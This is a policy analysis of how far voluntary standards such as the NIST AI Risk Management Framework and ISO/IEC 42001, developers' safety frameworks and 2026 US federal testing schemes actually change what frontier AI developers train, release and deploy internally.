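# How far voluntary standards and government procurement rules shape frontier AI developers

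## What are these instruments, and how could they affect a frontier developer?

Governments and expert bodies can use voluntary standards and procurement rules to influence companies without a law that regulates them directly. A voluntary standard is a published set of practices that no law obliges a company to follow. A procurement rule is a condition that a government sets on what it buys and from whom. Officials and standards committees in the United States and the European Union have applied both to artificial intelligence (AI). Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability and may be the hardest companies to influence this way.

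These instruments matter to the extent that they change what a developer trains, tests, releases or uses internally. A company can respond to a standard by only writing a new policy document, or it can drop a training method or hold a model back. Outsiders often struggle to tell these responses apart because both may lead to the same certificate.

Lawmakers have needed a more precise threshold than "the highest level of capability", so California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses one based on computing power. According to the text in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting both the original training run and later tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer, and those with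 annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

### The stages of development

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the science, a developer starts by collecting and cleaning data. In pre-training, it then feeds the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, staff refine the model by training it further on selected material, or by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the ones they don't. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification.

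The developer then builds the model into a system that people can use. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Finally, the developer decides who can use it. The company can use the model for its own work, which is called internal deployment, or it can deploy externally by selling access to the finished system or releasing the model itself, sometimes as a file that anyone can download. Updates continue after deployment.

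Recent gains in capability have come more from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use than from larger models, so a check on the original training run alone would miss much of what makes a model dangerous or useful. Government customers usually buy a system built around a model, and a supplier can meet many conditions on that system by changing a filter or the model's standing instructions, without changing the model itself.

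Internal deployment needs separate attention because a developer can do a great deal with a model it never sells. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes companies using highly capable models to automate AI research itself, with limited outside oversight. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that internal use also affects later releases, because the models a company uses internally help determine which products it can release and how soon.

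California's SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer that uses a new model only for its own research has not deployed it. Separate duties in the law cover internal use. A large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, every three months by default.

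### Who writes the instruments and whom they bind

People use the word "standard" for almost any published guidance on AI, but standards bodies use it more narrowly. *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a standard as a document that people reach by consensus and a recognised body approves. By that definition, ISO/IEC 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, is a standard, while NIST's own AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance. Neither creates a legal duty by itself.

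| Instrument | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What it governs | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, with public comment | Nobody | Process: how an organisation finds and handles risk | The company itself |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An international committee of national standards bodies | Nobody, unless a contract or law brings it in | Process and documents: how a company manages its AI work | An outside auditor, if the company seeks certification |
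| European harmonised standards | European standards bodies, at the European Commission's request | Nobody directly; following one helps to show compliance with EU law | Process, documents and some product properties, such as robustness | The company or an outside assessor, then regulators |
| Memos from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | OMB | Federal agencies | How agencies buy and use AI, including some model behaviour | OMB and the agencies |
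| Agency contract clauses | The buying agency | The supplier that signs | Whatever the clause covers: documents, data, permitted uses, model behaviour | The buying agency |

Only the contract clause binds a developer directly, and only if the developer wants the contract. An OMB memo affects a developer once an agency has turned it into a term of purchase. A developer that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal duties the standard covers, which is called the presumption of conformity. It may comply in another way, but then it has to prove compliance without that presumption.

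What each instrument governs matters as much as whom it binds. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, separates process-based standards, which require an organisation to follow certain procedures, from outcome-based ones, which require a system to reach a certain level of performance. He puts the NIST framework in the process group. The ISO/IEC reports on robustness and bias come closer to addressing performance, but even they often set no numerical thresholds. A developer can therefore follow such a document fully without its model having to reach any particular score.

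The table leaves out some arrangements because they are closer to agreements than to rules. In the same slides, NIST lists voluntary agreements with frontier developers among the tasks of its testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These agreements let government staff test models for national-security risks before release.

### From adoption to a changed model

For an instrument to have an effect, three things must happen in order. First, a developer adopts it, by choice or by signing a contract. Second, the developer's staff do something they would not otherwise have done. Third, that change alters the model or the way people use it.

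A hypothetical standard might ask companies to test every model for hacking skill before release. A company could adopt it by adding a line to its policy. Its practice changes if a team runs tests that it would otherwise have skipped or run after launch. The third step is acting on the results by retraining the model, blocking certain requests, delaying the release or limiting which employees can use it.

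A developer can decline to adopt a standard, and if the standard is purely voluntary, declining need not have any consequences. A developer that seeks certification can still leave out its model training, because auditors certify an organisation only within a stated scope. A valid certificate may therefore cover a cloud product but not the research group that trains the models.

A company can also adopt a standard in full without changing its practice. The best evidence comes from outside AI, in research on ISO 14001, the international standard for managing a company's environmental effects. *Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001* (Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2017) screened 2,796 papers from the two decades after the standard's launch and reviewed the 94 that met its criteria for rigour. Their findings conflict. Some studies credit the standard with less waste and better legal compliance,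 others find no significant environmental improvement, and critical studies report that many certified organisations never connected it to their daily work. Boiral and colleagues also think the literature as a whole leans towards optimistic results. This is weak support for the idea that certification changes behaviour, though some of the disagreement arises because researchers in this field have no agreed measure of environmental performance.

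A standard also changes nothing when the developer already did everything it describes. This is harder to notice than other failures because the developer adopts the standard sincerely and the auditor finds nothing wrong.

Even if a developer changes its practices, a process standard can still allow it to release a dangerous model. Staff can follow the procedure by identifying a danger, recording it and passing it to a senior manager, who also follows the procedure by accepting the risk and approving the release. Outcome standards would close that gap, but as Schiff points out, they can be hard to audit and easy to game. Under a contract, a supplier may be able to build a separate version for the government, with its own filters and instructions, without changing the model everyone else uses. Conditions on products sold also don't obviously apply to a model the company keeps in-house.

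The step from changing a developer's documents to changing its decisions looks hardest when models are used internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* identifies three gaps, one of which is the blurred boundary between "research", which rules tend to exempt, and "deployment", which they cover. A model that does real work inside a company can therefore end up exempt. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose the capabilities of such models, how staff use them, the safeguards around them and who governs them. This disclosure would give outsiders much more information than they have now, but a further step would be needed for it to change developers' decisions.

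### The case for standards

Standards can fail at many points, but Peter Cihon's *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), written at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made an early and detailed case for using them to govern AI. Cihon worried that countries competing for the AI industry would weaken their oversight. He thought the remedy did not need a new institution, because international standards bodies already had staff, procedures and decades of practice at spreading rules across borders.

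Cihon saw standards bodies as an efficient place for an AI researcher to seek influence, largely because of who makes the decisions. Anyone who wants to change a draft in a standards committee generally has to argue on technical grounds, and small compromises can settle a dispute because consensus does not require unanimity. Legislators hear experts briefly in testimony and then write the rule themselves, while expert groups at the United Nations produce only advice. To join one of the AI working groups at the IEEE, an engineers' association, a researcher had only to get in touch and express interest, without first winning an election or starting a mass campaign. Cihon also noted that some people working on AI safety feared that public campaigning would damage their cause.

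The committee cannot make firms follow a standard, but other institutions can press them to. Governments cite standards in regulation, and large companies require their contractors to follow them. Compliance can also help a firm in a lawsuit or lower its insurance premiums. Trade rules push countries towards international standards for products, although Cihon concedes that few disputes under those rules have succeeded. Government buyers can also require standards. In Cihon's example from the US Department of Defense, a project manager who wants to use a standard cites it in the request for proposals, the contract repeats it, and officials later check whether the supplier has complied. Individual managers decide whether and how to use a standard, so the pressure on suppliers varies from project to project.

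Cihon's evidence that this machinery can work comes mainly from two standards. By 2017 companies held nearly 40,000 certificates in 159 countries for ISO/IEC 27001, on information security. ISO 14001, on environmental management, had passed 360,000 certificates in 171 countries, even though certification could cost more than $100,000 per facility. These figures show that firms will pay for a voluntary standard, but they only count certificates, which is the first step of the chain. Cihon did not claim much more. He wrote that ISO 14001 had clearly not solved the larger environmental problems, and he called standards "a first step" in a short article a few months later, *AI & Global Governance* (2019).

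Cihon also concluded that market forces would not be enough to get a safety standard for fundamental research adopted, and this limit matters more for frontier developers than the rest of his argument. Companies readily adopt standards that make products work together, which he calls network standards, because each company gains when others join. Safety standards are often different. As with pollution, each firm does better by leaving the cost to others, so somebody has to reward compliance or penalize firms that don't comply. Those rewards come mostly from customers and regulators, and they weaken as the activity moves further from anything a customer buys. Cihon therefore thought AI researchers would have to build a safety standard for their research deliberately. He suggested starting with a checklist on which researchers record a project's specification, robustness measures and assurance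 methods before they begin. Outside certification would follow, and perhaps monitoring of large computing runs. The same limit plausibly applies to internal deployment of a frontier model, which is about as far from an ordinary sale as an AI company's work gets.

### The worry about cheap adoption

Critics of the voluntary route doubt that companies give up much when they do adopt a standard. Schiff describes persistent fears of "ethics washing", in which organisations use ethical commitments for appearance, and of selective compliance. He also describes industry racing to shape frameworks that look robust but stay friendly to business. If that is right, standards become easy to meet while committees are still drafting them. Cihon's account of Microsoft offers some support. The company placed experts on several national committees when it wanted an international standard for its Open XML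 document format, and it got one. Cihon tells the story to encourage researchers to take part, but it shows equally well how a large company can use the same openness.

A voluntary standard can fail to change developers' behaviour even if none of them acts in bad faith. Suppose a certificate would bring each of two developers $5 million in extra business. One already runs the tests that the standard describes and would pay $500,000 for the audit. The other would have to delay a release, at a cost of $50 million. The first certifies and the second does not. An observer who compares them afterwards would correctly find that the certified company is more careful, but might wrongly conclude that the certificate made it so. The second company would change its behaviour only if a legal penalty, a very large contract or the loss of customers made the certificate worth more than the delay.

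Proponents can fairly reply that a standard that requires little of the leaders can still improve the practices of the firms behind them. Cihon credits ISO 14001 with doing this among middle-tier companies that did not compete on their environmental record. But there are far fewer frontier developers than factories, and the leaders make the decisions that worry people most. The most useful evidence of an effect on the leaders would be a burdensome change they would not have made without the instrument, such as a later release, a different training method or tighter limits on internal use.

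## What do the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 require?

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 both describe how an organisation should manage the risks of AI, whatever kind of AI it builds. NIST released its framework in January 2023 after several public drafts and workshops, according to its overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. ISO/IEC 42001 followed that December. A company can use as much or as little of the NIST framework as it likes, but to earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate it has to meet every requirement in the standard's main clauses. Under both documents, the company itself decides how much risk is acceptable, and that decision largely determines what happens when a model turns out to be dangerous.

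### The four functions of the NIST framework

The core of the framework is a set of 72 short statements, each describing something a well-run organisation does or has in place. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) groups them under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

Govern covers the whole organisation. The company writes policies on AI risk, keeps an inventory of its AI systems, trains staff and assigns responsibilities. It also plans for failures in data or software from other companies. Under Govern 2.3, executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI.

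Map deals with one system at a time. Staff establish what the system is for, who will use it, which laws apply and what damage its errors could do. They estimate the likelihood and size of each impact, drawing on past incidents and feedback from people outside the team, and record how much risk the company will tolerate. By the end, the company should know enough to make a first decision about whether to go ahead.

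Measure is the longest function, with 22 of the 72 statements. The company chooses ways to measure the risks it has mapped, starting with the most significant, and records any risk that it can't or won't measure. Experts who didn't build the system, or independent assessors, take part in regular reviews. Many of the statements name a property, such as privacy, fairness or security, for the company to examine and document. Measure 2.6, on safety, is stricter. The company demonstrates that the system it is about to deploy is safe and that the remaining risk does not exceed its risk tolerance.

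Under Manage, the company uses the results to decide whether development or deployment should proceed, rank the risks and plan a response to the serious ones. It can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept a risk, and it documents the remaining risks to the system's buyers and users. It also needs a procedure for unforeseen risks and a way to switch off a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use.

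NIST also publishes a Playbook of suggested actions for each statement. Its *Manage* chapter recommends using test results from the earlier functions to weigh a system's risks against its benefits when deciding whether to proceed, and regularly documenting the trade-offs. It doesn't identify a test result that should rule out proceeding.

NIST says the framework's actions are not a checklist or necessarily an ordered sequence, and users may pick the categories that suit them. A company can therefore truthfully claim to use the framework after applying a handful of the statements. NIST doesn't certify anyone against it, so an outsider learns very little from that claim.

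### How much risk is too much?

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. Risk tolerance is an organisation's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives. The framework does not set a tolerance. Under the framework, companies should follow any existing legal or industry limits and define a reasonable tolerance themselves where there are none.

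Suppose two developers each estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that their new model will enable an attack costing $10 billion. The expected loss is $10 million a year. The first developer has decided to tolerate expected losses of up to $1 million a year, and the second up to $50 million. Under Measure 2.6, the first has to reduce the risk before it deploys, while the second can deploy immediately. Both have followed the framework, although most of the loss would fall on people who had no say in either limit.

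NIST has reasons for not setting a single limit on risk. Acceptable risk depends heavily on the use, and one number could hardly suit both a hospital and a video game studio. NIST also notes that experts don't agree on robust ways to measure AI risk, and that metrics can be oversimplified or gamed. It concedes that where people can't settle how much risk is tolerable, a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable. These are good reasons for flexibility across the whole economy. They are weaker reasons for flexibility among a few frontier developers facing similar dangers, because those developers' differences in risk tolerance mostly reflect the companies' preferences rather than their circumstances.

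NIST writes that if a system presents unacceptable risk, for instance because "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the company can manage the risk. This is the closest the framework comes to an instruction to stop. But it appears in the introductory discussion of risk, outside the 72 statements, and the company judges for itself whether a risk is unacceptable. NIST also acknowledges that using the framework will not, by itself, give an organisation the right incentives.

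### The generative AI profile and the pending revision

A profile adapts the framework to a particular technology or setting. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) covers models that produce text, images and other content. It lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens and suggests actions for each of the framework's functions.

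The list is much closer to what worries people about frontier models than anything in the original framework. It begins with easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under information security, it includes automated discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, which would make hacking easier. It also includes confident false statements, leaks of personal data, environmental harm and copyright infringement, and it does not rank the risks. One suggested action is to plan for halting development or deployment if a system poses unacceptable risk. As in the main framework, the company decides what is unacceptable.

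NIST limited the profile to risks that had empirical evidence by July 2024 and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. It judged, for example, that the language models of the time gave would-be biological attackers little more help than a search engine. A company that follows the text literally is therefore preparing for the models of 2024. NIST said it might add risks in later versions and recommended continuing to monitor how much AI tools could help with weapons planning.

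The main framework is due for revision too. According to the notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The revision was still in progress as of mid-August 2026. The deletions would most obviously affect the statements on workforce diversity and perhaps the one on environmental impact. None of them concerns who sets the risk tolerance. NIST is also extending the framework by sector, and in April 2026 released a concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure. That profile will guide infrastructure operators, so it would affect frontier developers mainly through what those operators ask of their suppliers.

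### The clauses of ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so it governs how an organisation runs its processes and not how well its product performs. It has the same structure as ISO 14001 and ISO/IEC 27001, the environmental and security standards that Cihon cited as successes. A company that already holds one of those certificates can reuse many of its procedures for document control, internal audits and management meetings. NIST named the draft of ISO/IEC 42001 among the standards it wanted to align its own framework with, so the two documents overlap a good deal.

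They differ in grammar. NIST describes outcomes, whereas the main clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 state what the organisation "shall" do.

| Clause | What the company must do | What the company chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3, scope | Set and document the boundaries of its AI management system | Which products, teams and sites fall inside |
| 6.1.2, risk assessment | Identify risks, estimate their consequences and likelihood, and compare them with its risk criteria | The criteria |
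| 6.1.3, risk treatment | Select responses and controls, and have managers approve the plan and the remaining risk | The controls, the managers and the amount of remaining risk |
| 6.1.4, impact assessment | Assess and document consequences for individuals, groups and societies | How much those consequences count in the final decision |
| 9.2, internal audit | Check at planned intervals that practice matches the standard and the company's own rules | The schedule and the auditors, who must be impartial |
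| 9.3, management review | Have top management review the whole system at planned intervals | What to change |

ISO/IEC 42001 differs most clearly from older management standards in requiring an impact assessment. Under clause 6.1.4, a company must assess how deploying an AI system, including its foreseeable misuse, could affect other people, and take the result into account in its risk assessment. Otherwise, a company that considered only its own losses could rate a harm to strangers as minor. Companies must repeat both assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes occur.

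Annex A lists 38 controls, or specific measures for treating risk, in nine groups. They cover topics such as AI policy, staff roles, data quality, and relations with suppliers and customers. The control on verification and validation, for example, requires the company to define how it will test a system and specify criteria for using those tests. The one on deployment requires it to write a deployment plan and make sure the system meets the appropriate requirements before launch. Another requires a way for people to report concerns about the company's AI work.

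The company doesn't have to apply all 38 controls. It compares the ones it has chosen with the list to check for omissions, then writes a statement of applicability that justifies each inclusion and exclusion. It can also design its own controls. For example, a developer could forbid any use of a model with serious hacking skills until a separate team has approved the safeguards. An auditor could then hold the developer to that rule, but the standard doesn't require developers to have one.

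### How certification works

ISO and IEC publish the standard but do not certify anybody. A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, usually a commercial audit firm. National accreditation bodies check the competence and impartiality of these firms against ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for certifiers, and, since 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, which is specific to AI management systems. Firms can also sell certificates without accreditation, but these certificates deserve less trust.

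The audit has two stages. In the first, auditors read the documents, including the scope, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability, to see whether the company is ready. In the second, they interview staff and sample records to see whether people do what the documents describe. If the auditors find a major failure, the company has to correct it before it gets the certificate. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year and a fuller audit at the end.

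ISO/IEC 42001 auditors do not normally test the AI model. For a hacking evaluation, they would look for a testing procedure, criteria for judging the result and evidence that staff applied both. If the procedure was too easy and the model passed, the auditors might well see complete records and miss the problem. A skilled auditor could question the method, but the standard sets no benchmark for judging it inadequate.

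The company proposes the scope of its certification, so it can leave out the group that trains its models. If the certification covers only an AI assistant built on that group's model, the auditors may treat the group much like an outside supplier. They would examine how the assistant team accepts and monitors new models, but not how the researchers train them or use them internally.

A large company may choose a narrow scope for innocent reasons, such as wanting to start with one product and extend the system later. Auditors should object if the scope makes no sense given the company's activities and obligations.

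### A worked example: a model that can attack on its own

Suppose a developer tests a model partway through training. In six of ten attempts, the model breaks into a simulated corporate network, takes control of the main servers and copies the data without human help. Training has three weeks left, the public launch is two months away, and engineers are asking to use the model for their own coding. The developer follows the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 in full, and its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the training group.

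Neither the NIST core nor the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 mention autonomous hacking, so a company tests for it only if it has decided to look for that risk. Companies that use NIST's generative AI profile have a reason to test, because the profile lists offensive cyber operations as a risk. If a test finds the capability, NIST's procedures for previously unknown risks apply. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the new capability plausibly counts as a significant change, which would require the developer to redo its risk and impact assessments.

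Under both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, staff record the test result, the test conditions, the likely victims, and the probability and severity of an attack. The NIST framework also calls for an estimate of how far the result applies beyond the test environment. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the impact assessment must consider criminal misuse of the model, because it is foreseeable, and the company must keep the record for its auditors.

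The developer then compares the finding with its own risk tolerance, or its risk criteria in ISO terms. If the criteria read "no model that can attack a network unaided leaves the isolated research environment", the developer can't launch the model or give it to its engineers for coding until the finding changes. If they read "senior management will consider serious cyber risks case by case", senior managers meet to consider the finding. An auditor could accept either version.

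Under the NIST framework, executives are responsible for deciding whether development should proceed. Under ISO/IEC 42001, managers designated by the company must approve both the risk treatment plan and the remaining risk. They can pause training, retrain the model to remove the hacking skill, add a filter that blocks hacking requests, restrict access or accept the risk as it stands. Neither document ranks these options. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises committees on writing safety into standards, does set an order of priority: first make the design itself safe, then add protective devices, and only then rely on information for users. That order would favour removing the skill over filtering requests, if removal is technically possible.

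Under NIST's Manage 1.4, the developer documents the remaining risk to buyers and users, and the Playbook suggests a procedure for disclosing it to them. Under the ISO/IEC 42001 controls, the developer identifies any reporting duties it already has and plans how it would tell users about incidents. Neither document creates a duty to warn the government or the owners of networks the model could attack. If the developer keeps the model in-house, it has no outside buyers or users to inform.

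If the managers choose the least demanding course, they finish training on schedule, let the engineers use the model, add a filter for customers, sign a record that the remaining risk is acceptable and launch on the planned date. NIST recommends stopping when a risk is catastrophic, but the managers may conclude that this one is not, and the guidance is voluntary anyway. They have violated ISO/IEC 42001 only if they broke one of their own rules. If they did, the auditors would record a failure, and the company would have to correct it and address the cause, which it might do by changing its conduct or rewriting the rule.

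The paperwork could still matter. A named executive who has signed a document showing what the company knew may be more careful. Investigators or a court might later read that document. An employee who disagrees can use a reporting channel and cite a written criterion. These pressures are real but indirect, and they work best on a company that already fears the consequences.

### How developers' own safety frameworks differ

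Several developers have published safety frameworks, which name the dangerous capabilities a company tests for, set thresholds and describe what happens when a model crosses one. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta mainly with ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI. The memo sets ISO/IEC 42001 aside because risk management is only one part of that standard, and it does not cover the NIST framework. Much of its analysis still applies to these two documents, since both rely on the same sequence of identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risk.

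The safety frameworks were far more specific than the standards. Under a standard, a company follows a procedure to discover its risks, whereas the frameworks began with a fixed list of risks, such as weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Some called for a deeper test when early signs of a dangerous capability appeared. Some tied results to decisions. Meta's thresholds, for instance, led to one of three outcomes: stop development, do not release, or release. In the worked example, such a rule would have replaced the open-ended management meeting with a default answer. The frameworks also described safeguards that the AI standards rarely mention, such as filters against misuse and release in stages.

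The standards cover the reasoning behind risk assessments more thoroughly than developers' frameworks do. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers seldom explained why they set a threshold where they did, or how a test score translated into the probability and severity of real harm. It was also unclear whether a "high" level for cyberattacks represented as much risk as a "high" level for biological weapons. Under ISO/IEC 23894, a company has to consider how to measure likelihood and consequences, how to keep those measurements consistent and how several risks might combine. Most frameworks also said little about whether the people in charge of safety would get enough staff and money, which is essential under the standards.

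Risk management standards usually start from a product's intended use, and a general-purpose model has no single intended use. Ziosi and colleagues point out that when a company deploys a model internally, it knows who is using the model, for what and on which systems. The ordinary methods in the standards could therefore suit internal use better than public release. If so, a frontier developer should certify its internal use before its products.

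A weakness of safety frameworks is that the company can move the thresholds it writes, and no outside body has to certify that it followed the policy. ISO/IEC 42001 certification involves outside auditors, but the standard sets no thresholds. A developer could combine the two by using its safety framework's thresholds as the risk criteria for its management system and including model training in the certified scope. Releasing a model in breach of the policy would then be an audit failure. The company could still revise its criteria, but it would have to document the change and show it to the auditors at their next visit.

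### Process standards and performance standards

The committees behind these documents did not set any thresholds. A process standard for hacking risk might read: "Before release, test the model's ability to attack networks and record the result." A performance standard might read: "Do not release a model that, with its safeguards on, completes more than one in twenty of these simulated attacks." The developer in the worked example could meet the first standard and still launch on time, but it could meet the second only if its safeguards cut the model's success rate from six in ten to one in twenty or lower.

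Process rules are easier to agree on and check than performance rules. As Schiff notes, an auditor can verify fairly clearly whether an organisation followed a procedure, although the procedure can turn into box-ticking. A performance rule lets the company choose how to meet the target, which can encourage better methods. Many standards mix the two.

The performance rule would change releases more, but its value depends on the quality of its test. The simulated network may be easier or harder to break into than a real one, and NIST warns that laboratory measurements can differ from risks in operation. The score also depends on how much effort the developer puts into testing. A model tested with poor tools will get a misleadingly low score, so some safety frameworks had testers give the model the extra software that real users would probably build around it.

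A threshold also needs a justification, and other industries have had longer to develop one. In aviation, the accepted limit is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers can work towards that limit because they have extensive data on how aircraft parts fail. Nobody has comparable data on frontier models, so a figure such as one in twenty would be partly a guess. Standards committees would also struggle to keep the figure current, since ISO reviews its standards only every five years.

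Ziosi and colleagues recommend a middle course for future standards on frontier AI. A developer would have to justify its thresholds in terms of likelihood and severity, and specify in advance which results would lead it to proceed, strengthen its safeguards, stop development or withhold a release. It would evaluate the risk before and after adding safeguards. The developer would still choose the thresholds, so one with a high tolerance for risk could set them where they rarely constrain it. But it would have to commit before it knew how its next model scored, when a strict limit is easier to promise.

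## What does voluntary federal guidance say about training and testing?

NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 leave companies to test their own models. The US government also has a small team that tests frontier models directly, and in 2026 the White House and the security agencies added more voluntary schemes. These efforts bear more directly on training and release decisions than the general risk standards do, but they all depend on the developer's consent.

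### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside NIST, part of the Department of Commerce. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name follows an executive order of 29 September that, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. In recent federal documents, "SI" therefore means roughly what "AI" meant before, and doesn't imply a system more capable than any human.

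The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes an apparent shift in federal priorities over the same period, away from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, and towards security concerns such as cyberattacks. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, cites two sources who say the centre's staff were still testing frontier models as they had under Biden.

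### What the testing agreements allow

The institute made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, giving NIST access to the companies' major new models before and after public release. In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models.

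For these tests, developers often supply a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, to show testers what it can do when it doesn't refuse. A model that refuses to write hacking software may still be able to write it, and a determined user may find a way past the refusal. Testers focus on abilities that matter for national security, including offensive hacking and help with developing weapons. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some tests happen in classified settings, which presumably lets the testers use information they couldn't share with the company.

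The centre can't demand access to a model or delay a release. Transformer points out that neither the rest of the federal government nor the developers have any legal duty to listen to its staff. A developer can refuse to sign a testing agreement, and one that signs can treat the results as advice.

A developer may still act on that advice, because government testers can find problems that its own staff missed. The UK's AI Security Institute also has no direct regulatory powers, yet OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the institute found. Neither company's documentation lists any found by the American centre, though the centre may have reported problems privately.

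A developer can truthfully say that the government tested its model, but outsiders, including customers, have little chance of learning how the model did. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the part of its website that described the three new agreements, without explanation, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

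### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group, describes it as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump had rejected on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it. His former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns. Much of the final order deals with the government's own cyber defences, and only section 3 concerns the release of frontier models.

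*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The government helps choose these outside organisations, which get the model early partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

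Unlike the computing-power threshold in California's SB 53, this one can catch a smaller model that good post-training has made skilled at hacking. But someone has to test a model to know whether the scheme applies to it. The order is also limited to cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered on that ground alone.

The timing leaves a large gap for internal deployment. Suppose a developer gives a newly trained model to its own engineers on 1 March and plans to release it to trusted partners on 1 June. Under the order, the developer would offer the government access at most 30 days before the partner release, so no earlier than 2 May. By then the engineers would have used the model for two months. If the developer never released the model to anyone outside, the 30-day period would never begin.

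Participation is voluntary throughout, and the order states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or government approval for developing or releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service says such a scheme could miss dangers if major developers decline to join, the criteria cover too few models, or the review is too short. It adds that joining may expose companies to more probing questions about their models' design and training data, which gives them a reason to stay out.

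Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's reading, puts more weight on the institutions the order creates. Once the NSA has both classified tests and staff who know how to run them, a future government could more easily make the tests compulsory. That government would still need legal authority that section 3 doesn't provide.

The order gives no named role to CAISI, the civilian team with the most experience of testing frontier models. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work on frontier models and consult NIST's director, among other officials. This leaves CAISI on the margins of the new scheme.

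### What is public about the August framework

On 3 August the White House said it had finalised the voluntary testing framework that the order called for. An official said agencies had met the deadline and were discussing next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The tests check whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, and developers choose whether to take part.

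The White House did not release the framework, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using them (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Without the document, outsiders can't tell what a participating developer has agreed to do after a bad result. The executive order doesn't require a developer to fix the model, delay it or explain a decision to go ahead.

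There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Detailed hacking tests could help attackers, and a developer that knew the exact tasks could train its model to score just below the threshold. But officials could publish the names of the participants and the steps that follow a bad result without revealing any test questions.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, and no outside expert checks either judgement. In October there was still no public definition of a covered model and no published criteria for choosing trusted partners. A company denied early access would struggle to show that the decision was unfair.

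### Did testing change any release?

Federal officials changed frontier releases in 2026, but they don't seem to have done so mainly through voluntary testing. Transformer reports that the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. It also reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in both cases.

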